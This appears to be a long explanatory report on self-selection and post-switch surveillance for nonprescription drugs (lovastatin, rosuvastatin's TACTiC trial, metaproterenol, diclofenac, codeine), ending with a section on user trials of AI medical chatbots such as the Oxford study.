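- About 41% were women, and nearly 38% of those women were under 55. That makes roughly one user in six a woman below the minimum age.

People's behavior was only somewhat better after they started the drug. The label advised a follow-up cholesterol test, and 63% of users had one. Of those, 36% had reached the LDL goal. So Merck could show that about 23% of all users reached the goal, although some who skipped the test may have reached it too. No new serious safety problems appeared.

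Many people in CUSTOM had asked a doctor before deciding. Eric Brass, a physician who analysed the data, saw this as a good sign, since nearly half of the high-risk users took the drug only after a doctor had approved it, according to HBW Insight's *Mevacor OTC Actual-Use Study Data May Answer Future NDAC Questions*. Most of the FDA's advisers saw it as a bad sign, because they thought doctors had made many of the correct choices and expected shoppers to consult doctors much less once the drug was on ordinary shelves. The advisers' reading seems safer, because the trial was meant to show what people do without a doctor, and choices made on a doctor's advice don't show that.

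In January 2005 the advisers voted 20 to 3 against approval. They agreed unanimously that the people Merck was targeting should take a statin. They also agreed that 20 mg was safe without liver tests, and all but one accepted the risk of muscle damage.

### SELECT and the third vote

The FDA refused the application and asked for a label that more people would understand, as FDAnews' *FDA Reviewers Indicate Mevacor OTC-Switch Application Not Convincing* (2007) reports. Merck simplified the rules so that buyers needed only one additional risk factor. It also added a decision tree to the label and put a refrigerator magnet in the box to remind people to call a doctor about muscle pain.

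It then tested the result in SELECT, a self-selection study of more than 1,400 people at 14 sites. Participants judged the drug in a mock shop where a pharmacist could answer questions. About 72% chose correctly, whether the label they saw was based on LDL cholesterol or total cholesterol, according to The Hospitalist's *FDA Panel Rejects OTC Switch for Lovastatin*.

That result looks weaker when split up. Of the 662 people who saw the LDL label, 439 correctly said the drug was not for them, 34 correctly said it was, and 189 were wrong. If all 662 had said no, the number of correct answers would have been 439 plus the number of people who had wrongly said yes. So if more than 34 of the 189 mistakes were wrong yeses, a blanket no would have been more accurate than the participants' own judgment. If half were, the drug was right for only about a quarter of the people who said yes.

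Other results from the study suggest that people often wrongly judged the drug suitable for them, and that some of these mistakes were dangerous. About 30% of participants with heart disease, diabetes or a past stroke said they would buy the drug, though they needed a doctor's care, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Panel Considers Allowing Over-the-Counter Sales of Low-Dose Cholesterol Medication*. Almost a third of would-be buyers who already took a cholesterol drug planned to take lovastatin as well, Public Citizen told the 2007 panel. Combining the two raises the risk of muscle breakdown. Of the women who judged themselves suitable, 29% were under 55. Statins then carried the FDA's strictest pregnancy warning, although the evidence of harm to a fetus came mainly from animals and scattered reports.

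The advisers met in December 2007 and voted 11 to 2 that SELECT had not shown that consumers could choose correctly. They voted 10 to 2 against approval, with one abstention. William Shrank of Harvard Medical School said, "Patients couldn't figure out whether the drug was for them." The FDA again did not approve the switch.

### How a safe drug can do harm

Statins cause severe liver damage in roughly 0.001% of users, according to the figures von Oiste collects, and muscle complaints are less than one percentage point more common on a statin than on a placebo. Still, a wrong choice can harm people, and the harm depends on who they are.

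People at low risk gain very little from statins. Von Oiste's review estimates about 22% fewer major heart attacks, strokes and similar events for every 39 mg/dL drop in LDL. Among 1,000 people with a 10% chance of such an event over ten years, a drop of that size would spare about 22 people an event. If their chance were 2%, it would spare about four, and the other 996 would have paid for a daily pill for ten years and run its small risks without benefit. Lovastatin was to cost about a dollar a day.

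A low dose of a statin helps someone who would otherwise take nothing, but it may leave people at high risk undertreated. A man who has had a heart attack needs a larger reduction in cholesterol than 20 mg of lovastatin is likely to give him, and he may stop seeing his doctor because he thinks he has dealt with the problem. Unlike a failed contraceptive, an inadequate dose goes unnoticed until he has another heart attack.

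Two of the advisers who favoured approval thought their colleagues were comparing lovastatin with the wrong alternative. Alastair Wood, who chaired the 2005 meeting, pointed out that most people at risk were getting no treatment at all. In 2007 Thomas Pickering of Columbia University called statins "incredibly safe" and saw nonprescription sale as a plausible way to reach these people. Michael McClung, who voted no in 2005, was unsure whether nonprescription sale would work better than seeing a doctor. The dispute depended on how many buyers would otherwise have gone untreated, which neither CUSTOM nor SELECT could measure.

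### Simvastatin in British pharmacies

In July 2004, regulators in the United Kingdom let pharmacies sell a 10 mg dose of another statin, simvastatin, without a prescription. British law has a class of medicine that customers can buy only from a pharmacy, under a pharmacist's supervision. The Hospitalist noted that pharmacists had to go through a questionnaire with each prospective user. Several of the American advisers who voted against lovastatin in 2005 said they would have supported it under such an arrangement, but the United States had no equivalent class.

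The British product sold poorly, and its manufacturer eventually dropped it. Because sales were weak, there is little evidence about whether the questionnaire stopped unsuitable people from buying it. The weak sales also count against the hope that untreated people will start buying statins once they no longer need a prescription. Someone who feels well and has never had a cholesterol test has no obvious reason to ask a pharmacist for a statin.

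### The rule on additional conditions

The FDA created something closer to the British questionnaire with its December 2024 rule on additional conditions for nonprescription use (ACNUs). The rule places the new requirement on the company rather than the pharmacist. It took effect on 27 May 2025, four months late, after the Trump administration froze new regulations.

The condition is for drugs that consumers can't choose and use correctly from the label alone. Hayes (2025), in *Convergence*, reports that Theresa Michele, then head of the FDA's nonprescription drugs office, advised companies to first write a complete label, including every important warning from the prescribing information, then improve it and test it on consumers. They should propose an extra condition only if people still choose or use the drug wrongly. Michele complained that companies often leave out warnings they don't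 like, which makes a label easier to understand but less safe.

The FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024), which introduces the rule, also requires a company that already sells the drug on prescription to file a separate application for the nonprescription version. The company can keep selling both, even at the same strength and for the same use, because the FDA treats the condition as a meaningful difference between them. This could reduce one drawback of a normal full switch, since insured patients could keep getting the prescription version.

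The condition may govern the choice of the drug, its use, or both. The company has to operate the condition as the FDA approved it. If the approved version has buyers answer the questions again before every order, the company can't drop the repeat check to save them time. If the company departs from the approved condition, its product may be legally misbranded and therefore unlawful to sell.

Companies must also report to the FDA when a condition fails, for example when a software fault lets people buy without answering the questions. The agency narrowed this duty after companies objected to the burden of the original proposal. Even a broad duty would miss the failures that companies don't notice, since the questionnaire can't distinguish a buyer who lies about a past heart attack from one who never had one.

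The FDA estimated that an ACNU would save a consumer $33.62 per purchase in doctors' fees, travel and waiting time, with a range of $0 to $67.23. It did not forecast total savings, because it had little idea how many companies would apply.

### The TACTiC trial

AstraZeneca, which markets the statin rosuvastatin as Crestor, had already funded a large trial of such a condition, called TACTiC. The cardiologist Steven Nissen of Cleveland Clinic led the trial. He blamed earlier refusals on too much reliance on drug labels, which people don't read well.

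The researchers built a web tool that asked for a person's age, cholesterol results, blood pressure, illnesses and medicines. It applied the 2018 American treatment guidelines and returned "OK to use", "Ask a doctor" or "Do not use". TACTiC participants only had to enter their information correctly, whereas shoppers in CUSTOM had to combine it all themselves.

People aged 20 to 75 answered advertisements for a study about heart health. Cleveland Clinic's *Web App Enables Safe, Effective Nonprescription Statin Use* reports that 12,624 people completed the questions. Of these, 10,332 (82%) got the answer "Do not use" and went no further, and 1,196 of the other 2,292 entered the study.

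A clinician then interviewed each participant online without knowing what that person had entered in the tool, and judged separately whether a statin was suitable, using verified laboratory and blood pressure results. Participants who qualified could buy up to 90 days' supply of 5 mg tablets by post. They had to answer a shorter questionnaire before each reorder.

The tool and the clinicians agreed in 90.7% of cases (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 92.3%). By the end of six months, the final outcome was correct for 98.1%. The American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024) reports that average LDL fell by 35.5%, from 139.6 to 88.1 mg/dL. Twenty-seven participants had serious medical events, including one sudden death, and the researchers judged that the drug caused none of them.

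The cholesterol result is more convincing than the diaries in the Opill trial because a blood test is hard to fake. The 35.5% fall is about what one would expect from people who take the drug nearly every day. Roughly 84% of participants had the follow-up test, compared with 63% of users in CUSTOM.

### False answers and other doubts

TACTiC's 90.7% can't be compared directly with SELECT's 72%, because SELECT's score included everyone who looked at the label, while TACTiC's included only people the web tool had let through. Clinicians never checked the 10,332 people it rejected, some of whom may have needed a statin. More of them would qualify today, because new American guidelines in 2026 widened the group who should take one, and the tool would need an update to match.

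The agreement rate also does not show how dangerous the mistakes were. The tool and the clinician disagreed on about 111 participants, and a mistake about a person slightly below the risk threshold counts the same as one about a person whose other medicine makes a statin hazardous. The researchers also planned to count forgiven answers as correct, according to a copy of the trial's registration on trials.co.

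The participants were not the people who most need easier access. Only 4.1% of them, about 49 people, had limited literacy, and the FDA usually wants a much larger share in consumer studies. The tool was in English. Four-fifths of the participants were white, although by von Oiste's figures 58% of eligible white adults in the US already take a statin, compared with 34% of eligible Hispanic adults. Participants also had to have recent cholesterol results or be willing to get them, whereas Michele's ideal drug for an ACNU would need no laboratory test.

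False answers are harder to assess. Among the people the tool accepted, the trial would have caught many false answers, because clinicians checked the cholesterol and blood pressure figures. But those participants had joined a medical study and had an interview ahead of them, and neither constraint would apply to a customer at home. If the website allowed another try, someone it had rejected could leave out an illness or enter a lower blood pressure.

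Anxious healthy people and patients who want to avoid a doctor might lie to get a statin, but most people have little motive to, because the drug gives no pleasure and has little resale value. The trial result therefore can't be applied to products that people badly want to misuse, or to vetted access to an AI model, where the people the check is meant to stop are the most likely to lie.

A consultant quoted by Hayes in October 2025 expected AstraZeneca to be the first company to apply under the new rule. In late July 2026, fourteen months after the rule took effect, the FDA's web page *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) still stated that the agency had approved no drug under it. At the end of August, von Oiste was still arguing for nonprescription statins as a future step. An approval since then is possible, but the first nonprescription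 statin in the United States would have been major news.

### When most interested people should not take the drug

The FDA tolerated worse self-selection with Opill than the overall scores from SELECT might suggest. By the agency's count, only 27% of the women who should have ruled out the pill or asked a doctor first did so, but women in that group were just 5% of those who considered it. In SELECT, at least 439 of the 662 people who saw the LDL label, or 66%, were unsuitable. When most of the people considering a drug are unsuitable, many will wrongly choose it even if the public is careful.

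More evidence that lovastatin was safe would have done little to change this, because the advisers already accepted Merck's safety evidence. Merck lacked a way to steer the drug towards people who would benefit, and two rounds of label changes didn't provide one. AstraZeneca's web tool is a more promising solution because it takes the hardest part of the decision away from the buyer.

Refusal also had a downside. Von Oiste cites a modelling study that estimated nonprescription statins would prevent 68,534 deaths from heart disease and stroke over ten years. That figure is too precise, and it depends on who would buy the pills and whether they would otherwise have seen a doctor. In 2000, Tamborlane proposed comparing nonprescription use directly with prescription use, but CUSTOM, SELECT and TACTiC all went ahead without a prescription group.

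## Drugs returned to prescription, and how the harm was found

Consumer studies end when a regulator approves a switch. After that, many more people use the drug than took part in any trial, including some whom researchers would have excluded. Post-switch surveillance means collecting data on use and harm from that point on. If enough harm emerges, the regulator can reverse the switch, making the drug prescription-only again.

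Regulators returned an asthma inhaler to prescription in the United States in 1983, a painkiller in the United Kingdom in 2015 and low-dose codeine in Australia in 2018. The United States acted five months after the first over-the-counter sale, the United Kingdom 19 months after an official warning, and Australia almost ten years after the first formal proposal. Yet the evidence of harm was strongest for codeine and weakest for the inhaler.

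### Where the data come from

Surveillance usually starts when doctors, pharmacists, companies and patients report adverse events to the regulator. These are harmful episodes that the drug may or may not have caused. The reports can reveal a danger nobody expected, but the regulator can't calculate a rate from them because it doesn't know how many people took the drug without trouble.

The FDA's handling of metaproterenol, an asthma drug that people could inhale or swallow, shows how hard it is to judge harm from the number of reports. In a final rule in the Federal Register (1986), the agency counted over 100 reports about the swallowed forms between 1974 and 1984 and fewer than 50 about the inhaler, and gave this as a reason to keep the swallowed forms on prescription. But the difference could equally mean that more people swallowed the drug than inhaled it. The FDA also cited stronger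 evidence, a study of children in which headache, dizziness and heart discomfort were more common with the swallowed form.

Most harm also goes unreported. Until 2018, Australian pharmacies sold tablets that combined codeine, a weak opioid, with paracetamol or ibuprofen without a prescription. By early 2014, the database of Australia's drug regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), held 59 reports of ulcers or bleeding linked to codeine with ibuprofen or similar drugs, and 57 of liver damage linked to codeine with paracetamol. Over five years, one South Australian hospital admitted 30 people 99 times for misusing such tablets. The national and hospital counts cover different periods and kinds of harm, but the national count should be much larger than one hospital's if most harm were reported.

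Poison centres get calls within hours of an overdose and record which product was involved, so their figures are good at showing sudden changes. They show slow damage poorly, because someone who bleeds from the stomach after months of taking 30 tablets a day has no particular moment at which to call.

Hospital and death records capture the most serious harm but often omit where the drug came from, which regulators need to know. Codeine contributed to 1,437 deaths in Australia between 2000 and 2013. Investigators traced 24% of them to a prescription product and 16% to one bought without a prescription, but the source in the other 60% was unknown. In most of the deaths, codeine was one of several drugs involved.

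Sales figures are the most complete source, but they count packs and don't identify who took the tablets. Medical records describe patients in detail, but doctors rarely record what a patient bought in a shop. *Impact of codeine rescheduling on prescribing of codeine and other opioids* (Cangadis‐Douglass, Xia and colleagues, 2024) used records from 464 general practices but could not follow anyone from nonprescription codeine to a prescription, because no database consistently records nonprescription use.

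Pharmacists catch some mistakes before they cause harm. Gauld and Sullivan (2018), in *Double-Dosing and Other Dangers with Non-Prescription Medicines*, surveyed pharmacies in New Zealand and got 246 replies. In 38% of them, staff described stopping customers from taking two anti-inflammatory painkillers at once. The respondents had a stake in the results because the government was considering letting supermarkets sell some of these drugs, but a supermarket would have had nobody to notice the mistake. American shops can sell any nonprescription drug without a pharmacist, so the United States mostly lacks this source of evidence.

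### Metaproterenol: five months on sale

On 26 October 1982 the FDA proposed to allow nonprescription sale of inhalers containing metaproterenol, a drug that opens the airways during an asthma attack. The agency relied on published research and on nine years of reports from prescription use, which had raised no serious alarm. The proposal was part of a monograph, a rule listing ingredients that any company may sell without individual approval. The agency had not consulted its outside advisers on lung drugs.

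During the 60-day comment period, four people or organisations wrote to the FDA about metaproterenol, and three were in favour of selling it without a prescription. Boehringer Ingelheim, the only American manufacturer of the inhaler, began doing so in January 1983, and doctors who treated asthma protested loudly. Many had not known about the plan because few of them read the Federal Register.

They feared that teenagers would misuse the inhaler and that patients would lose contact with their doctors. They also worried that a patient whose breathing eased for a few hours might put off going to hospital while the attack got worse. Some pointed to asthma deaths in Britain and Australia in the 1960s, which researchers had linked to similar inhalers sold without a prescription. Experts on the other side denied that nonprescription sales had caused those deaths, and some commenters thought metaproterenol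 was safer than the asthma inhalers already sold over the counter.

The FDA convened its advisers on 13 and 14 May 1983, and they voted four to three to return the drug to prescription. The manufacturer stopped nonprescription sales that month, and on 3 June the FDA announced that the inhaler was prescription-only until the agency reached a final decision. But it said that the balance of risks and benefits still favoured nonprescription sale, and when it reopened the record for comments, it received no new data supporting the restriction.

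So surveillance played almost no part in this reversal, which the trade newsletter Pink Sheet attributed mainly to opposition from medical specialists. The specialists may still have been right. Five months of sales would have been too short to detect a small rise in asthma deaths, and the absence of reported harm is weak evidence of safety.

Boehringer later applied again without any new studies. The FDA had advised it to get the medical societies' support first, but none endorsed the application. In May 1986 the advisers reviewed the whole class of inhalers and found too little evidence for nonprescription sale. Among other things, they lacked data on how much a doctor's supervision improved patients' use of inhalers. Nobody would measure the benefit of a prescriber's involvement for Opill or the statins either. The final rule of October 1986 left metaproterenol out.

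Under the original plan, the FDA would have known less about the inhaler just as many more people could get it. Companies selling a drug under a monograph generally didn't have to report adverse reactions, while companies with an individual approval did. Congress narrowed that gap in 2006 by requiring reports of serious adverse events for monograph drugs too.

### Diclofenac: a risk too small to see

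Diclofenac is an anti-inflammatory painkiller, related to ibuprofen. British pharmacies began selling low-dose tablets without a prescription in 2008, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Risk of heart problems prompts removal of OTC diclofenac*. Adults and children over 13 could take up to 75 mg a day for at most three days, and the largest pack held nine 25 mg tablets.

In June 2013 a European review concluded that diclofenac carried a higher risk of heart attack and stroke than ibuprofen or naproxen. The evidence was clear for people who took 150 mg a day for a long time. The British nonprescription limit was 75 mg a day for three days, but the reviewers could not rule out a risk at lower doses.

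The Commission on Human Medicines, which advises the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), at first wanted to keep diclofenac tablets on sale without a prescription, but with stronger warnings and without colds and flu among the approved uses. In August 2013 the MHRA opened a public consultation on whether to change nothing, strengthen the warnings, or return the tablets to prescription. The MHRA's *Consultation on availability of diclofenac as a pharmacy medicine* (2013) records the advisers' worries that people at high risk of heart disease are hard to identify and that buyers might combine diclofenac with other painkillers of the same type. The British Pharmacological Society argued for the return to prescription because safer drugs such as ibuprofen were available.

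On 14 January 2015 the MHRA chose the third option and made diclofenac tablets prescription-only. *Diclofenac tablets now only available as a prescription medicine* explains that the advisers could not rule out a risk of heart problems even at a low dose or after short use, and now thought patients needed a medical review before taking the tablets. Sales without a prescription had to stop the next day. The agency recalled stock from pharmacies but did not ask customers to return tablets they had bought, and it let pharmacies keep selling diclofenac gel.

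The MHRA cited no heart attacks among people who had bought the tablets, and ordinary surveillance would probably not have found a pattern. Suppose a million people each take diclofenac for three days, and three in 1,000 of them would normally have a heart attack in a year. About 25 would have one during those three days even without the drug. If the drug raised the risk by 40%, there would be about ten more. Each would look to the doctor like any other heart attack, and the patient might not mention the tablets. The MHRA had to rely on evidence from heavier prescription use because data on nonprescription users were unlikely to show whether the tablets raised the risk.

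Nobody had measured the risk at that dose, but returning diclofenac to prescription did little harm to patients, because someone with a headache could buy ibuprofen from the same shelf. If diclofenac had been the only nonprescription drug of its kind, the same evidence would have made a much weaker case for restricting it. Nine days later, however, the Pharmacy Guild of New Zealand, whose members profited from selling the drug, supported keeping it on sale in that country's pharmacies (*Guild supports continued sale of non-prescription diclofenac*, 2015).

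### Codeine: from 77 cases to a national ban

Codeine never had to pass the kind of test Opill did. *From over‐the‐counter to prescription only* (Dobbin, 2020) traces codeine's easy availability to a 1931 drug treaty. Germany, the leading producer, refused to sign unless codeine faced lighter controls than other opioids.

The evidence for low-dose codeine was thin. A review for the TGA of 14 trials with 788 participants found that the combined tablets relieved pain in the first few hours, but could not determine how much of the relief came from the codeine. Codeine works only after the body converts it to morphine, and people differ genetically in how well they do this. Between 5% and 10% of people get very little effect, while others produce dangerous amounts of morphine from a normal dose. Hardly anyone knows which group they are in, so people could not judge from a label whether the drug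 suited them.

Most of the physical damage came from the ibuprofen or paracetamol combined with the codeine. People who became dependent on codeine took more and more tablets, and so took huge doses of the other drug too. A tablet that combined codeine with ibuprofen went on sale in Australia in 2002, and Dobbin dates the first signs of misuse to 2005.

The case for action came from outside the reporting system. In June 2008 Dobbin and a colleague sent the regulator's scheduling committee 77 cases of people dependent on codeine with ibuprofen. They had found the cases rapidly through direct contact, according to a later submission published by the TGA (2015). Those affected took an average of 50 tablets a day and had done so for two and a half years, and one had died. Dobbin and his colleague proposed returning the combination to prescription. The health department then asked every state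 and territory for similar data. All reported serious harm, but their data were too patchy to analyse.

The committee chose a milder step. From May 2010, customers had to ask a pharmacist for codeine painkillers, and a pack could hold no more than five days' supply. Misuse continued. At one treatment unit in South Australia, the yearly number of people who needed help with codeine dependence rose from 31 in 2002–03 to 174 in 2013–14.

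In October 2015 the responsible health department official announced an interim decision to make all codeine prescription-only, then postponed the final decision after receiving a large number of comments. Drug companies and the Pharmacy Guild of Australia opposed the change, while many doctors and some pharmacists supported it. Sales of nonprescription codeine were nearly $116 million a year and accounted for between 5.9% and 8.6% of pharmacies' net profit, by Dobbin's figures. The final decision came on 20 December 2016 and took effect on 1 February 2018.

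### How researchers measured the effect

Comparing the year before a change with the year after can mislead if the numbers were already moving. An interrupted time series deals with this by projecting the earlier trend forward and comparing it with what happened. In its simplest form, researchers fit the equation

Y = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − T)

where Y is the monthly count, t is the month and T is the month of the change. D is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. The starting level is a and the earlier trend is b. The two numbers of interest are c, the sudden jump or drop in level, and d, the change in slope.

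Suppose a poison centre gets 100 calls in the first month and one fewer each month after that. The trend predicts 76 calls in month 25. If a new rule takes effect that month and the centre gets 40 calls, the drop in level is 36. Someone who compared 40 with the average of the previous two years, about 88, would credit the rule with a drop of 48.

The method can't separate the effect of the rule from that of anything else that happened in the same month, so researchers often track a second series that the rule should not affect, such as calls about other drugs. Advance notice can also distort the trend. Australian pharmacies stocked up after the announcement, and in August 2017 they bought almost twice as much nonprescription codeine as predicted. To avoid this distortion, University of Sydney researchers who studied the change left out the 13 months from January 2017.

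The study used national sales data and calls to the New South Wales poison centre, which handles about half of Australia's poisoning calls. Low-strength codeine here means tablets containing at most 15 mg, which had been sold without a prescription.

| Measure | Change in level | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of low-strength codeine | −87.3% | −88.5% to −85.9% |
| Sales of high-strength codeine | −4.0% | −19.6% to +14.6% |
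| Overdose calls, all codeine | −50.8% | −79.0% to −22.6% |
| Overdose calls, high-strength codeine | −37.2% | −82.3% to +8.0% |
| Overdose calls, other opioids | −4.4% | −33.3% to +24.4% |

The table includes only calls about intentional overdoses. Those involving low-strength codeine fell by 79%, according to Painaustralia's *Codeine use and harms in Australia*. The drop in sales is beyond doubt, and the drop in overdoses is very likely real, though its size is uncertain. The evidence is weakest on whether people switched to other opioids, which opponents cared about most. The interval from −33% to +24% is compatible with no switch, but also with a rise of almost a quarter.

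Other data make a large rise unlikely. Dobbin cites a study of national sales that found no increase in stronger opioids. Cangadis-Douglass and colleagues found no increase in prescriptions for other opioids at the Victorian practices they studied. Codeine prescriptions jumped by 76 patients per 10,000 relative to other opioids, then declined. Their coefficients imply that the codeine rate returned to its earlier level after about 21 months, although it would have been lower if the previous decline had continued. Victoria was introducing a prescription monitoring system around that time, which may explain part of the later fall.

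At one Brisbane hospital, codeine-related visits fell 53%, from 163 in the year before the change to 77 in the year after. This comparison doesn't account for any trend already under way. *Over-the-Counter Drug Misuse and Dependence* overstates the result by reporting the 53% as a fall in hospitalisations in Australia.

Australia may also have been lucky. *The impact of codeine rescheduling on non-opioid analgesic use* describes a global review which found that people often turn to something else when a drug becomes harder to get. When the United States tightened controls on the opioid hydrocodone, its use fell somewhat, but prescriptions for other opioids rose.

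### Did people in pain lose out?

About 77% of the consumers who commented on the Australian plan opposed it. One objected to paying about $40 to see a doctor for a drug that "the vast majority of people" used sparingly and responsibly. The objection has force. If most buyers took a few tablets a year for a bad headache, they had to pay to see a doctor because of a problem that other people had.

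People probably lost little pain relief when the low-dose codeine products returned to prescription. Tablets that combine paracetamol with ibuprofen work at least as well, and they remained available without a prescription. Dobbin reports that rising sales of paracetamol, ibuprofen and their combinations made up for most of the lost codeine sales.

This raised the worry that heavy users had swapped codeine for dangerous amounts of paracetamol. But a study that followed regular codeine users for a year found that their doses of paracetamol and ibuprofen were significantly lower at the end than at the start, probably in part because they had been getting both drugs from the codeine tablets. The national sales figures had suggested the opposite because they combined these people's purchases with everyone else's.

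Access may have become less equal. In the Victorian records, 11.4% of people with a codeine prescription before the change lived in the most disadvantaged areas, compared with 9.2% of those who had one only afterwards. The share from the least disadvantaged areas was 32.6% in the first group and 36.2% in the second. Poorer patients may have been unable to afford the visit, or their doctors may have been more reluctant to prescribe, but the records don't show which.

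Cangadis-Douglass and colleagues conclude, from their own results and earlier studies, that the feared harm to patients did not occur. Prescription records are weak evidence for that conclusion, because they would miss a woman who used to buy codeine for her migraines and now puts up with the pain. The published plan for the study of regular users, *Impact of Removing Nonprescription Codeine in Australia*, describes asking participants directly about pain, cost and access, but people who take codeine every week don't represent those who bought a pack once a year.

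### Smaller packs instead of prescriptions

A regulator can also tighten the terms of sale without returning a drug to prescription. Loperamide, sold as Imodium, is an opioid that treats diarrhoea and has little effect on the brain at normal doses. Some Americans took enormous doses, which can fatally disturb the heart's rhythm, to get high or to ease withdrawal from other opioids. The FDA warned of the danger in 2016 and asked manufacturers in 2018 to shrink their packs. In 2019 it approved new packaging that limited a carton of tablets or capsules to 48 mg, in individually sealed blister doses.

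At the maximum nonprescription dose of 8 mg a day, a carton lasts six days, and the label limits use to two. The packaging rule therefore barely affects ordinary buyers. Someone who wants 200 mg can still get it, but has to buy five cartons and push 100 tablets out of the foil one by one.

How well such obstacles work depends on who is misusing the drug. They may deter a curious teenager, but Australia's 2010 pack limit did little for people already dependent on codeine, most of whom bought from several pharmacies. Britain cut its codeine packs to 32 tablets and added warnings about addiction, and the MHRA later told the TGA that sales had fallen. But sales could have fallen because cautious customers bought less, while dependent ones bought as much as before.

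### How common reversals are, and what delays them

There is no reliable count of reversals, because the FDA's public list of switches records only approvals and the cases are hard to put in one category. Metaproterenol was sold without a prescription under a proposed rule that the FDA never made final. Diclofenac tablets returned to prescription, but the gel stayed available without one. Codeine had been sold over the counter for decades without going through a modern switch, and the Canadian province of Manitoba ended nonprescription sales two years before Australia did.

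A count of reversals would also miss failed attempts. In July 1995 the FDA proposed to end nonprescription sale of asthma products containing ephedrine, an ingredient in illegal drug production. According to the Federal Register (1995), the Drug Enforcement Administration had told the FDA's advisers that illicit use was a serious public health problem. The FDA withdrew the proposal ten years later and asked for additional labelling instead, according to its *Rulemaking History for OTC Bronchodilator Drug Products*. If reversals were rare, that could mean either that regulators choose well or that they seldom detect the harm.

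The metaproterenol reversal was fast mainly because it faced few obstacles. A single company made the inhaler and stopped selling it before the FDA's order. Patients had been buying it without a prescription for only a few months, and the people who objected to those sales were organised specialists whom the agency needed. Codeine, by contrast, was in dozens of products. Half a million Australians were using it for non-medical reasons by 2016, pharmacies made good money from it, and many customers relied on it. With each year of delay, more people would resist a change.

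Poor data slowed the response further. While nobody could tell whether a fatal dose had come from a doctor or a shop, opponents could blame prescriptions. The mild step of 2010 then added several years, because the regulator had to wait to see whether it worked. None of the three regulators cited a threshold, set before nonprescription sale began, for returning a drug to prescription. Each debated what level of harm was acceptable only after the drug was on sale.

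The last stage, between decision and effect, involves a trade-off. British pharmacies had a day to take diclofenac off the shelves, and nobody was dependent on it. Australia gave 13 months' notice for codeine, which let pharmacies stock up and people keep taking it, but a sudden end would have sent thousands of dependent people into withdrawal before doctors and treatment clinics were ready for them.

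## Trials of what people do with AI

AI developers mostly test their models without users, by giving a model exam questions or written cases and counting the correct answers. The trials that come closest to studying actual use give people a model and a task, then measure what those people achieve. Such trials are slow and still rare.

The best trials of what people do with AI have a comparison group, which the trials of Opill and the statins lacked. Researchers decide at random who gets the model, so they can see how well similar people do without it.

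### The Oxford trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots, which are built on large language models (LLMs), help people decide what to do about symptoms. The University of Oxford team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and ran the trial online from August to October 2024.

Participants read short scenarios that began with words like "You have a persistent headache". The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. After each one, participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that could explain each case, and a participant's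 conditions counted as correct if they included at least one from that list.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

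| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% |

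heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that people using a chatbot named a relevant condition significantly less often than the control group, which had no chatbot and named one 47% of the time. The four groups were about equally good at choosing a course of action. Overall, 43% of their answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and all the groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

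On their website, Bean and colleagues sum up their results as "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and say that people are better off searching online or using their own judgment. That goes further than their data. The chatbots made no detectable difference to the course of action people chose, which is the measure that matters most for a patient's safety.

### Where the conversations broke down

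Participants often failed to give the model relevant information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out something important, though the missing details came up later in seven of them. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, and got narrow answers.

Even more information was lost between the conversations and the participants' final answers. Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but no more than 34.5% of final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 39% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

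The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

These failures resemble those in the statin studies, where shoppers with the right criteria in front of them still misjudged whether they met them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between what patients say and what a model needs the "preformulation gap". Doctors deal with this problem by asking questions. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis a doctor reached from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final diagnosis.

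### Why ordinary tests missed this

The Oxford team also tested the same models with a benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers, which developers could say they already use to check medical ability. It had 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, covering the same conditions. The models usually passed. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of the people who used that model got the matching scenario right.

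The team also replaced the participants with an AI instructed to play a patient, which is a cheap and increasingly popular way to test chatbots. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their choices were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one. Scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were only slightly easier for real people, and how often simulated patients named a relevant condition in a scenario was unrelated to how often real people did.

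A bad test score can mislead too, although there is less evidence of this. Command R+ was the worst of the three models at naming conditions on its own but the most likely to mention a relevant one in conversation, though that lead could be due to chance. More recently, researchers tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, on written cases without users. It underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that people could treat at home, according to *CARE-Bench* (2026). But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such figures partly reflect the format of the test's questions. A trial with users would settle this better than more written cases.

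### Has the gap closed with newer models?

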